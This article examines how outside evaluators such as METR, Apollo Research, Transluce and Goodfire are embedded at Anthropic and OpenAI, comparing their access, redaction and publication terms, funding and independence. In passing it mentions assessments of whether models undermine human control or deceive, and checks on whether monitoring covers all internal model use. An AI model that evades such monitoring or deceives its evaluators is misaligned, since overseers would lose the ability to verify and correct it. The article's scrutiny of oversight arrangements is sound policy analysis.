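On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for evaluators to work inside AI companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Amodei wrote that the evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" a few days later.

In private negotiations, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were as late as 5 October both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources, though Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, only the usual power to redact confidential information.

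On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. One of them set out its own terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The two main arrangements differ considerably:

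| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Scope | Access roughly like that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed claims about whether models try to undermine human control |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Only agreed models and periods; OpenAI selects which employees take part |
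| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. Apollo can suggest employees it would like to talk to.

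The rule on conversations may matter most. Apollo says, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo can't find this in the records and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether accurate information from its employees is published.

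OpenAI's other three projects are narrower still:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It sets its own priorities within agreed limits.
- Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
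- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help monitor and correct training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

These projects concentrate on how models behave and whether safeguards work. They could reveal an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but they probably won't settle whether a model can build a browser exploit or help a novice make a virus. At Anthropic, SecureBio is checking claims about biological weapons, but it has less access than METR and can publish only with Anthropic's approval. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

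In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators but argued that it didn't meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. On the published terms he seems to be right, while METR's access at Anthropic comes much closer to that level.

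Employees also have to feel free to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell from the public statements who is right, but either way, employees who fear for their jobs may avoid unplanned conversations with evaluators. SB 53, as passed, protects some safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator.

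Access doesn't help much without enough people to use it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a whole AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His criticism is fair if readers expect them to assess everything Anthropic does. Six people could still check a few important claims thoroughly, as long as they, not Anthropic, choose which ones.

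### Payment, confidentiality and the next invitation

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money has a reason to judge it leniently. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. CNBC quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking who will pay evaluators. Possible sources include governments, charities and a levy on the whole industry. A government may want to protect national companies, and a charity may have its own views about AI. A fund with many contributors would at least make an evaluator less dependent on any one of them.

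Money can also reach an evaluator later, for example through an acquisition. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but the offer shows why readers need to know about more than fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends disclosing all financial relationships, requiring a waiting period when people move between auditors and developers, and setting standard terms so that a developer can't choose the auditor with the easiest ones.

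Even an evaluator that takes no money needs developers to keep inviting outsiders in, and this concern influenced how parts of METR's Hugging Face report were drafted. Developers might pass over a non-profit known for harsh reports. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so they wouldn't have to explain passing one over.

Confidentiality agreements make this harder to detect. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluation firm from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent. Companies have also discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. These restrictions could prevent leaks of trade secrets, but there are few qualified evaluators, and someone who has worked inside two companies is well placed to notice when one is unusually careless.

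Some protections don't require revealing secrets. An evaluator can publish what it asked to see, what the company refused and how many days it had. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential condition of its work at OpenAI. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims, which makes it harder for them to offer only vague praise. For example, if a developer claims that its monitoring covers all internal use of a model, evaluators can look for a single use that it missed.

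*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes adding a non-profit body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees auditors of public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work, so auditors would risk losing it if they were too lenient. That threat would matter only if developers needed an accredited auditor, and under a voluntary pledge they can do without one.
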